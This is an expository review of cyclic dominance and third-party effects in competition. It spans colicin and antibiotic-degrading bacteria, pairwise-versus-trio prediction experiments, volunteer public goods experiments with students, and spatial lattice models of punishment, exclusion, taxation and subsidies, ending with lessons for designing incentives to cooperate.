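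The mouse experiment showed the direction of the loop but not that the loop can preserve diversity. By week seven, the producer had disappeared from all but two of the E1 cages. Almost every mouse carried one dominant strain at a time, so a cage resembled a lattice with only three sites, where any loop would soon lose a strain by chance. In some cages, strains that seemed to have vanished reappeared, probably because a few bacteria had survived undetected. The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reported at the time that some researchers were not yet convinced.

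### Bacteria that shield their neighbours

In the colicin loop, each strain can beat one rival without help. A strain that breaks down an antibiotic, by contrast, can change what happens between two other strains.

In *Counteraction of antibiotic production and degradation stabilizes microbial communities*, Kelsic, Zhao and colleagues (2015) looked for this effect in *Streptomyces*, soil bacteria that make many antibiotics. They grew pairs of colonies one centimetre apart for 13 days and then covered the plate with fluorescent *E. coli*. If one colony made an antibiotic, the *E. coli* could not grow near it, which left a dark zone around the colony. If the second colony had no effect on the antibiotic, the zone extended equally far in all directions. If the second colony weakened the antibiotic, the zone was smaller on the side facing that colony.

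Among 54 such combinations, weakening was common and strengthening was rare. In follow-up tests with penicillin-like antibiotics, Kelsic and colleagues chemically blocked the enzymes that break these antibiotics down, and confirmed that the breakdown contributed to the protection. These results are direct evidence that a third party can change the outcome between an attacker and its victim, which is the premise of the protection rule in the vortex model.

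The plates did not test whether this protection lets species coexist. For that, Kelsic and colleagues relied on models. In their well-mixed version, a sensitive cell dies if there is a producer close enough to kill it and no degrader close enough to save it. The probability of death is

exp(−K_D X_D) × [1 − exp(−K_P X_P)],

where X_P and X_D are the shares of producers and degraders, and K_P and K_D are the areas over which they act. At K_P = 12 and K_D = 3, with three species in equal shares, the probability is 0.36. Without the degrader's protection it would be 0.98.

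When each species made one antibiotic, broke down another and was sensitive to the third, all three could coexist even with complete mixing. If they resisted an antibiotic without breaking it down, mixing destroyed the community. Breakdown supported coexistence best at intermediate strength. If it was too strong, the antibiotics had little effect and the fastest-growing species took over.

Kelsic and colleagues also tested free riders, including a strain that saved energy by no longer breaking down an antibiotic. This strain could not invade if its growth advantage was small, because it also lost its resistance to the antibiotic. Punishment in the public goods game is different, because a cooperator who stops punishing loses no protection. In the fastest-growing species, a strain that stopped making its antibiotic could replace its parent strain, but the three species still coexisted.

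*Coexistence rules for small, antagonistically interacting microbial communities* reports that protection alone is not enough for strains to coexist stably. In an exhaustive search of small well-mixed communities, no set of up to four strains had a stable mixture with one antibiotic. With two antibiotics, only two arrangements of three strains did, and both included a strain that shielded another.

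Real *Streptomyces* have at least one property that this mechanism requires, which is bistability. *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria* (2016) found that in many pairs, whichever strain starts out more common wins. It also proves that any community held together by antibiotic production and breakdown must contain bistable pairs. It is unknown whether the tested strains would coexist in larger groups.

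### Can pairs predict trios?

If a third species often reversed the outcome between two others, pairwise competitions would poorly predict what happens among three species. Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017), in *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, tested this with eight species of soil bacteria. They ran competitions between pairs and then among all 56 possible trios. They put each culture through five cycles of 48 hours' growth followed by 1,500-fold dilution, then counted the colonies of each species.

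The prediction rule is that species that all coexist in pairs should survive together, and that a species should die out if any of the survivors excludes it in a pair. The rule predicted survival in trios with about 90 per cent accuracy. For groups of seven or eight species, it reached similar accuracy only when it also used the results from the trios.

The experiment's supplement, *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, reports only one trio in which the starting mixture consistently affected which bacteria survived. Two other trios gave inconsistent results, probably because the bacteria evolved during the experiment.

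So a third species seldom overturned the result of a pair in these cultures. But the rule can be right even when one species needs another to survive. Suppose A excludes B, B excludes C, and A and C coexist. The rule correctly predicts that A and C survive, yet C would have died out if A had not removed B. Similarly, the punishing class C3 survived among defectors because C5 eliminated the defectors in time. A high success rate for the rule is therefore evidence that a third species seldom changes how two others compete, but not that it seldom saves one species by removing its competitor.

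The cultures were also liquid, so lasting domains with boundaries between them did not form. A third species that matters only when it sits between two others would have had little chance to affect the outcome.

Rock-paper-scissors loops also seem to be rare among soil bacteria. Higgins, Friedman and colleagues (2017), in *Co-occurring soil bacteria exhibit a robust competitive hierarchy*, tested 20 strains that live together in nature and found a strong competitive ranking. A presentation by the Gore Lab, where this work was done, reports that none of the 1,140 possible trios formed a loop. When all 20 strains grew together, only three highly competitive ones survived.

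By contrast, *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (2023) calls cyclic dominance widespread among microbes, on the grounds that loops will tend to arise whenever strains are sensitive to some of their rivals' toxins but not to others. The two views may be compatible, since strains chosen for their toxins are more likely to form loops than strains that happen to share a patch of soil. But the count of 1,140 trios was systematic, whereas the case for widespread loops relies more on particular examples.

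The strongest evidence that a species' survival depends on more than its pairwise contests comes from communities that were already stable. *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities* (2023) describes hundreds of pairwise competitions among members of 12 such communities. In most pairs, one species excluded the other, even though both persisted in the full community under identical conditions. *Microbial communities are more than the sum of their parts*, an account from CNB-CSIC, a Spanish research institute involved in the work, says that other members prevented these extinctions. The pairs again formed a clear hierarchy, so the other members did not prevent the extinctions through rock-paper-scissors.

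The choice of communities may explain much of the difference from Friedman and colleagues' results. They combined species without knowing whether the mixture would last, while the 12 communities were already known to last. A species that can persist only with help from others is more likely to be found in a community that has kept all its members.

A more recent experiment had a result between these two. *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion* (2025) added competing bacteria to a community of *E. coli* and yeast and followed the mixtures for seven days. The results from pairs of species were inconsistent with the outcomes in 8 of the 36 three-species cultures (22 per cent). In all eight, yeast survived although the pairwise results implied that it would not.

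The partnership also became better at excluding competitors. The original *E. coli* and yeast coexisted with 5 of 11 competitors. After 4,000 generations of evolution, the pair excluded 11 of 12, including some that could beat yeast alone. This resembles one-sided shelter in the public goods models, with *E. coli* protecting the yeast.

The outcome of competition sometimes depends on a third species only under certain conditions. In *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners* (2021), one strain of *E. coli* displaced another from every starting mixture when amino acids were plentiful, whether or not a third bacterium was present. The two strains could coexist when the third bacterium, on which both relied, limited their growth.

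These experiments suggest that most pairwise contests between bacteria still have the same winner when a third species arrives. But exceptions are common enough, especially in established communities, that pairwise tests alone can't show which species will last. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, published in 2026, still treats the reliability of pairwise predictions as an open question.

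### Students who could opt out

The clearest human evidence for a loop of three strategies comes from the voluntary public goods game. *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) reports an experiment with 280 biology students in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six students from a group. Each could either take a fixed €1.25 as a loner or join the game and decide whether to contribute €1.25. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 3.6 and shared the money equally among those who had joined.

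A euro contributed returned 60 cents to the contributor in a group of six but €1.20 in a group of three. When players decided whether to contribute, they did not know how many others had joined.

For the first seven rounds, the screen showed false results. Some groups saw mostly defectors, some mostly cooperators and others mostly loners. This let Semmann and colleagues test each link of the loop separately, and all three held. In round eight, loners were most common in groups that had seen mostly defectors, cooperators in groups that had seen mostly loners, and defectors in groups that had seen mostly cooperators.

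The display was accurate for the remaining 50 rounds. When the most common strategy changed, it changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the other. Semmann's thesis, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), compares the results with the theory:

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Loners, as a share of all choices | at least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators, as a share of those who joined | 38% | 43% |
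| Defectors' average payoff | €1.25 | €1.46 |
| Cooperators' average payoff | €1.25 | €1.32 |

The cooperators' payoff did not differ significantly from the prediction. Opting out sustained cooperation but did not raise anyone's earnings much, as the Red Queen argument implies. Six cooperators would have earned €3.25 each.

Cooperation stayed higher than is usual late in a compulsory public goods game, but that comparison is with other experiments, because all 20 groups in this one could opt out. The students also had no fixed neighbours, so the results support the loop in a well-mixed population but do not test the travelling fronts of the lattice models.

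### Do people copy better-paid neighbours?

The volunteering experiment shows that people's choices respond to what others do, but it does not show that people imitate each other. Cooperation became the most common choice when the screen showed mostly loners, whereas students who simply followed the majority would have opted out. The students might have copied the few high earners on the screen or worked out for themselves that contributing is worthwhile in small groups.

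Experiments on fixed networks give more direct evidence. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 people play with their neighbours, either on a lattice or on a network where some players had many more neighbours than others. Cooperation reached the same level on both, similar to that in groups without a fixed structure. Players were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had just done so, but their neighbours' payoffs did not seem to matter.

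Rand and colleagues (2014) reached a different conclusion about structure in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. Cooperators in their experiment paid a cost per neighbour to give each one a benefit. Cooperation stayed high on a fixed network when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, as theory predicts. Payoffs may therefore explain part of the disagreement, because a network might help only when cooperation is profitable enough. Both experiments gave players two choices, so neither can show what a third strategy would do.

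The finding that payoffs did not matter is a more serious problem for the lattice models. In those models, a punisher at a boundary helps a cooperator by reducing the defector's payoff. If people respond only to how many neighbours cooperate, a fine that leaves the defector's behaviour unchanged will not make a neighbouring cooperator more likely to keep contributing. The fine could still lead the defector to contribute, but these models leave out that kind of deterrence.

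People also change strategy for no obvious reason. Traulsen and colleagues (*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, 2010) measured how players on a virtual lattice changed their choices and found that spontaneous changes were more frequent than many models assume. Random switching destroyed cooperation in some of the models described earlier when it was frequent enough.

Repeated games of rock-paper-scissors provide some evidence that cycles can arise without simple imitation. In *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game*, Zhou (2016) reviews evidence that groups of players can cycle through the three choices together and that players' next move depends on how their last one turned out. Zhou also cautions that it is still quite unclear how people make these decisions.

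### What nobody has tested in people

No experiment appears to have directly tested in people whether a third strategy can reverse a contest between two neighbours. The alliance between punishers and excluders, the protective layer of defectors around punishers, and indirect competition between two kinds of cooperator also appear not to have been tested directly in people. No experiment seems to have made whole combinations of strategies compete across a boundary. Semmann's thesis cites experiments in which the opportunity to punish sustained cooperation, but these do not show that punishers need a particular partner.

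Size and time are both obstacles to seeing these dynamics in experiments with people. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' 1,229 players would not fill a lattice 36 players wide, while the pool-punishment loop emerged from a random start only on lattices more than 1,500 wide. Punishers and excluders needed about 4,000 steps to eliminate defectors, but the students played only 57 rounds.

A test of a single boundary would need far fewer people. Experimenters could fix the strategies of the players around two neighbours, replace one cooperator with a punisher or an excluder, and see whether the two then change their behaviour as the models predict. Since the payoffs would be known exactly, they could also tell whether people respond to earnings or only to how many of their neighbours contribute.

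## What this means for designing incentives to cooperate

In the lattice models, judging a fine or a rule of exclusion only by whether the players who use it can beat defectors can make it look more or less effective than it is. At r = 2, punishers and excluders removed defectors together, although each had failed when combined only with cooperators. With harsh individual fines between 0.997 and 1.48, punishers beat defectors on their own but lost in most runs on small lattices when cooperators were present.

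Adding a second incentive can do as much harm as adding cooperators. In their 2011 game, Szolnoki and colleagues found settings where defectors won because peer and pool punishers were both present. At r = 2 and a punishment cost of 0.1, peer punishers using the weaker kind of fine could beat defectors only if the fine exceeded 0.978. Somewhat below that value, a large enough domain of pool punishers could advance into defectors. But a single peer punisher inside the domain could destroy it, because peer punishers bear no punishment cost where there are no defectors and so spread among pool punishers. Defectors then took over the whole lattice. At these fines, pool punishment would have succeeded if tested alone, but adding peer punishment to reinforce it would have made it fail.

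Testing one strategy at a time can also suggest an upper limit on fines that a mixed population does not need. At r = 3.5, Chen and colleagues found that if all contributors punish with the same probability, raising the fine first increases the share of contributors and then reduces it, because punishers' costs rise with the fine. When six classes of contributors with different punishment probabilities faced defectors together, the share of contributors never fell as the fine rose.

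### A sequence of tests

A more reliable procedure has four stages:

1. Test each cooperative strategy alone against defectors.
2. Test each pair of cooperative strategies against defectors.
3. Test the full set of strategies together.
4. Repeat the full test with one strategy removed at a time.

The first stage identifies strategies that can support themselves, and the second finds pairs that work together, such as punishers and excluders. The full test shows what happens when every strategy is free to spread, and removing strategies one at a time shows which ones the result depends on. For six cooperative strategies, this sequence takes 28 tests instead of the 63 needed to try every combination, so it can miss a group of three that works only as a whole.

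Tests of an incentive should include plain cooperators, since almost any incentive allows players to contribute without enforcing it. The tests should also include removing harmful strategies. In the game with antisocial punishment at r = 3, punishers won only because plain defectors kept antisocial punishers away from them, and removing only cooperative strategies would not have shown this.

Random starts can miss the most stable outcome even on large lattices, so each stage also needs prepared starts and the stability test described earlier. A low mutation rate also helps show whether a population that has eliminated defectors can still resist them when they return.

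### Punishing harder where most players cooperate

*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* compares two rules for deciding when to punish harder. Its four strategies are cooperators, defectors, uniform punishers and norm-responsive punishers. A uniform punisher fines each defector in its group the same amount, at a fixed cost per defector. A norm-responsive punisher sometimes doubles both the fine and the cost. Under the first rule, it doubles them in groups where at least half the members contribute (three or more out of five). Under the second, it doubles them in groups where fewer than half contribute. A norm-responsive punisher judges its five groups separately, so it can punish hard in one and lightly in another.

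The choice of group matters because of how doubling changes payoffs. In a group with p punishers and d defectors, doubling adds one payment per defector for each punisher and one fine per punisher for each defector. Cooperative groups have few defectors and can have many punishers, so doubling there lowers each punisher's payoff only slightly and can lower each defector's payoff a lot.

At a step in the boundary, a uniform punisher makes ten payments and the defector beside it pays ten fines. Doubling in cooperative groups changes this to 13 payments and 17 fines. Doubling in the other groups has the opposite effect, with 17 payments and 13 fines. The table gives the punisher's lead over the defector it faces, for r = 2.5, a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.4, when all the contributors are punishers of one kind:

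| Kind of punisher | Lead on a straight boundary | Lead at a step | Fine needed to lead at a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.2 | −1.5 | 0.65 |
| Doubles in cooperative groups | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Doubles in less cooperative groups | 1.1 | −2.8 | 0.72 |

The simulations used lattices of up to 1,200 by 1,200 players and lower noise than most of the models above (K = 0.1). At r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4, defectors no longer dominated the lattice once the fine passed about 0.46, when doubling occurred in cooperative groups. Norm-responsive punishers jumped to about 80 per cent of the population just above that fine and remained more common than uniform punishers at all the higher fines tested. When doubling occurred in less cooperative groups, the threshold was about 0.54. Uniform punishers then did nearly all the punishing, and norm-responsive punishers almost disappeared.

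One simulation run shows how the first rule works. It started with a lattice of 200 by 200 players divided into four bands, one for each strategy, and a fine of 0.5. Norm-responsive punishers formed a narrow strip between the cooperators and the defectors, which shielded the cooperators and advanced into the defectors. Each defector that switched to contributing also made the neighbouring groups more cooperative, so the double fine applied further along the boundary. Defectors died out, leaving 7.5 per cent cooperators, 49.5 per cent uniform punishers and 43 per cent norm-responsive punishers. Under the second rule, defectors took over the whole lattice within 3,000 steps.

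### What the saving of 15 per cent compares

The fine of 0.46 is 15 per cent below 0.54. Both fines come from populations that contain uniform and norm-responsive punishers, and the populations differ only in where the norm-responsive punishers double their fines. The paper's abstract describes the difference as a saving compared with uniform punishment, but the paper reports no run in which uniform punishers faced cooperators and defectors without norm-responsive punishers.

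Since uniform punishers contributed most to sustaining cooperation under the second rule, 0.54 may be close to the value they would need by themselves. It may also be too high or too low, because norm-responsive punishers affect the early contests before they disappear. The fourth stage of testing would fill this gap.

The saving also applies only to the basic fine, not to what players actually pay. At the threshold fine of 0.46, each norm-responsive punisher in a cooperative group reduces a defector's payoff by 0.92 and bears double the usual cost of punishing. A lower basic fine is therefore weak evidence for the lower total cost of enforcement described in the paper's title.

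The advantage also has limits. When the lattice started with blocks of 20 by 20 players of the same strategy, the threshold under the second rule fell to 0.51, which narrows the gap to about 10 per cent. At r = 2.5, both rules failed once the cost of punishment exceeded about 0.7. At r = 4 and a cost of 0.9, cooperators and defectors each held about half the lattice under both rules, with few punishers or none. Even with these limits, extra punishment achieves more in cooperative groups, and the payoffs explain why.

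### Paying others to punish

In the mercenary game described earlier, the punishers, called mercenaries, contribute nothing to the public good. At r = 3, with no tax and a fine of 0.4, mercenaries hold the whole lattice when their cost is low. As the cost rises, they first share the lattice with cooperators, then coexist with cooperators and defectors through cyclic dominance, and finally lose to defectors.

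Lee and colleagues found that average income was highest when the mercenaries' cost, G, was intermediate, because mercenaries are free riders too and a higher cost keeps their numbers down. If cooperators make up a share x of the population and mercenaries the rest, average income per group is 2x − (1 − x)G. At G = 0.1 there are no cooperators and everyone loses 0.1. At G = 0.25, the basic game's results imply that cooperators should hold about half the lattice, which gives an average income of about 0.88. Lowering the cost of policing in this range would therefore eliminate the cooperators.

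A tax moves money to mercenaries. Everyone pays it in every group they belong to, and the mercenaries in that group split the proceeds. With a tax of 0.2, a lone mercenary in a group of five collects 1, while five mercenaries collect 0.2 each, which only returns their own tax. Lee and colleagues found that this tax eliminated the loop and reduced the range in which defectors won outright. But it also let mercenaries crowd out cooperators at much higher punishment costs, so the two coexisted only when punishment was expensive.

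The fine mattered more with the tax than without it. At a fine of 0.1, cooperators never survived. As the cost rose, mercenaries gave way to a mixture of mercenaries and defectors, and then to defectors alone. At a fine of 0.2, there was also a range where cooperators and mercenaries coexisted, and average income again peaked at an intermediate cost. That range ended abruptly between a cost of 0.87, where the mixture of cooperators and mercenaries spread into an area of defectors, and 0.88, where defectors replaced the cooperators and coexisted with the mercenaries.

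Lee and colleagues conclude that a tax is justified only if punishment is costly, and that those who receive the tax should have to impose a substantial fine.

### When a better public good ends cooperation

In *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023) brought contributing punishers back into the taxed game. Their four strategies are cooperators, defectors, punishing cooperators and punishing defectors, and both kinds of punisher share the tax. They simulated 14,641 combinations of r, fine, cost and tax.

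If the tax exceeded the cost of punishing, punishing cooperators usually took over, almost regardless of r. This happened because at most five punishers share the five tax payments from a group, so each gets back at least one full payment. When that payment is larger than the cost, punishing is profitable and cooperators gain nothing by leaving it to others. A tax of this size therefore solves the problem of second-order free riders, at least where everyone can be made to pay.

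With a lower tax, increasing r could eliminate cooperation. At a cost of 1, a tax of 0.2 and a fine of 0.9, cooperators and defectors coexisted when r was high. As r fell, cooperators declined and then died out. When r fell further, cooperation suddenly returned because plain cooperators, defectors and punishing cooperators formed a loop. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this loop at r = 3.2.

Lowering r, the productivity of the public good, directly helps defectors against cooperators. When the strategies beat each other in a loop, though, the one that beats defectors gains, which here is the punishing cooperators. This is the same logic as survival of the weakest. Conversely, trying to help cooperators by raising r could eliminate them, because raising it above the loop's range would leave only defectors.

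Raising the fine can also fail to increase cooperation until the fine reaches a threshold. With a tax of 0.3 and r = 3.6, low fines led to a mixture of plain and punishing defectors. Higher fines eliminated the punishing defectors, because they fine one another, and left only plain defectors. Cooperation appeared abruptly at a fine of 0.27. Someone who raised the fine in small steps and watched the number of contributors would have seen no progress before that, and might have given up.

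### Subsidising or removing free riders

Whether second-order free riders, the cooperators who don't help with enforcement, do harm depends on the incentive, so it is worth finding out before penalizing them. In the exclusion game at r = 3.8, penalizing them would be a mistake when exclusion is expensive, because excluders then need cooperators to protect them from defectors. In the game with harsh individual fines, cooperators undermine punishers, so the same penalties could help.

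Subsidies can also be misdirected. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) simulated cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders on a 100 by 100 lattice. An outside institution could raise or lower the payoff of any of these strategies by 1 per interaction. The players played a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing.

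Paying plain cooperators did not increase cooperation and sometimes sped up its decline. Two subsidised cooperators earn 4 each, still less than the 5 a defector can earn. The subsidy also makes cooperating without punishing more attractive, which probably weakens the strategies that hold defectors back. Paying punishers, or punishers and rewarders together, raised cooperation the most. In one set of runs, adding plain cooperators to the recipients lowered cooperation each time.

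Among the penalties, only penalising defectors consistently helped cooperation. Penalising punishers and rewarders, as a government might if it regarded them as vigilantes or bribers, reduced cooperation almost to zero. Even penalising defectors preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation when punishing or rewarding reduced a player's own payoff by 0.6 and changed the other player's by 3. When the other player's payoff changed by 1 or less, cooperation disappeared whatever the institution did.

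### More cooperation can mean less income

A policy that maximises cooperation may still leave people worse off. If a player spends 1 to give a partner 3, their combined income rises by 2. If the player spends 1 to take 3 from a defector, their combined income falls by 4, and only the resulting cooperation can make up for the loss.

Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, compared peer punishment with peer reward in a well-mixed population of 50. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward produced higher total income in most cases. Making punishment more powerful for the same cost usually reduced total income further.

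They also studied an institution that pays for rewards or fines, and subtracted its spending from the population's income. When each unit spent on rewards raised cooperators' payoffs by only 0.7, income after this spending was highest with a reward of about 1.2, and only half the population cooperated. When each unit spent on punishment lowered defectors' payoffs by 3, it was highest with a fine of about 1.6, and 80 per cent cooperated. In both cases, stronger incentives would have produced more cooperation, but the extra spending would have exceeded the benefit.

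Mutation kept bringing defectors back in these populations. On a lattice without mutation, peer punishers stop losing income to punishment once the last defector is gone, while pool punishers and mercenaries keep losing it forever. Han and colleagues found that more frequent mutation made peer punishment even worse for total income, which fits the idea that returning defectors keep peer punishers losing income. So the case against punishment is strongest where defectors keep returning or where enforcers must be paid even when there is nothing to enforce.

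The 2026 Nguyen study, which had no mutation, also found that punishers increased cooperation more than rewarders did, while rewarders increased income more. Defectors survived in every outcome of its lattice simulations, so punishing them kept reducing the punishers' income.

Several other models distinguish between maximising income and promoting cooperation at the lowest cost. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025), Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues found that the payment to cooperators that gave the highest income on a lattice often differed from the cheapest one that achieved a similar level of cooperation. In their well-mixed examples, the two payments were the same when selection was strong and payments reached cooperators without loss. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) proves that, in well-mixed populations,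 the best incentive is either zero or close to a value given by a simple formula.

Raising cooperation and raising income do not always conflict. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (2026), groups switch between a more valuable and a less valuable game, and cooperation and income rise and fall together. Since results differ between models, each test of an incentive should record both the number of contributors and income after all costs.

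### From lattices to institutions

The same incentive can succeed or fail depending on who meets whom. Without a tax, mercenary punishment leads to universal defection in a well-mixed population, but on a lattice it can eliminate defectors. Most real populations are somewhere in between. Farmers along an irrigation canal, who keep the same neighbours for years, are closer to the lattice, while customers of an online market, who may never meet twice, are closer to the well-mixed population. Designers need to know which case a population resembles before they apply a lattice result to it.

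Cooperators can shield excluders, and norm-responsive punishers can shield cooperators, only while the protectors stay between their partners and the defectors. If people often change jobs or neighbourhoods, this protection may not last long enough to matter.

Foresight probably makes fines more effective than the models suggest, because a person who expects a fine may start contributing before anyone has to impose it. But people can also foresee that others will do the punishing, and become second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, before they see anyone else succeed that way. The experiments in which neighbours' payoffs seemed not to affect people's choices also give reason to doubt predictions that rest on small differences in payoff.

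Partner choice changes how much people lose by excluding defectors. Excluders in the models accept a large loss in payoff to keep defectors out of fixed groups. Where people can leave a bad group and form another, they may lose little by excluding defectors, and contributors may find one another without having to spread by imitation. The models discussed here provide little evidence about which alliances would then still be needed.

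These differences matter for the policy advice in the paper on context-sensitive punishment, which recommends making penalties depend on local compliance, sending inspectors to the edges between compliant and non-compliant areas, and avoiding heavy sanctions in the worst areas. The paper also cites experiments in which people adjusted their punishment to how common cooperation was. Those experiments make the punishers' behaviour more believable, but they don't show that the policy would work. In the model, areas with low compliance improve because cooperation spreads into them from the edge. If people in those areas don't imitate their more compliant neighbours, or have none, lighter enforcement could leave the areas as they are.

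In these results, the outcome changes suddenly when the cost of policing rises from 0.87 to 0.88 of a contribution, so a policy can work well right up to the point where it fails. No government could control the cost that precisely, which makes the exact thresholds the least useful part of the results for an institution. It is safer to choose settings that work across a wide range of costs and fines, even if they are not the best for any one combination.

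The test sequence can also be used outside lattice models. An institution considering fines and exclusion could introduce fines in some communities, exclusion in others, both in a third set and neither in a fourth. If the effect of both together differs from the sum of their separate effects, the incentives interact, whatever the reason. The trial would need enough communities to distinguish an interaction from chance, and enough time for people to learn that they can leave enforcement to others.
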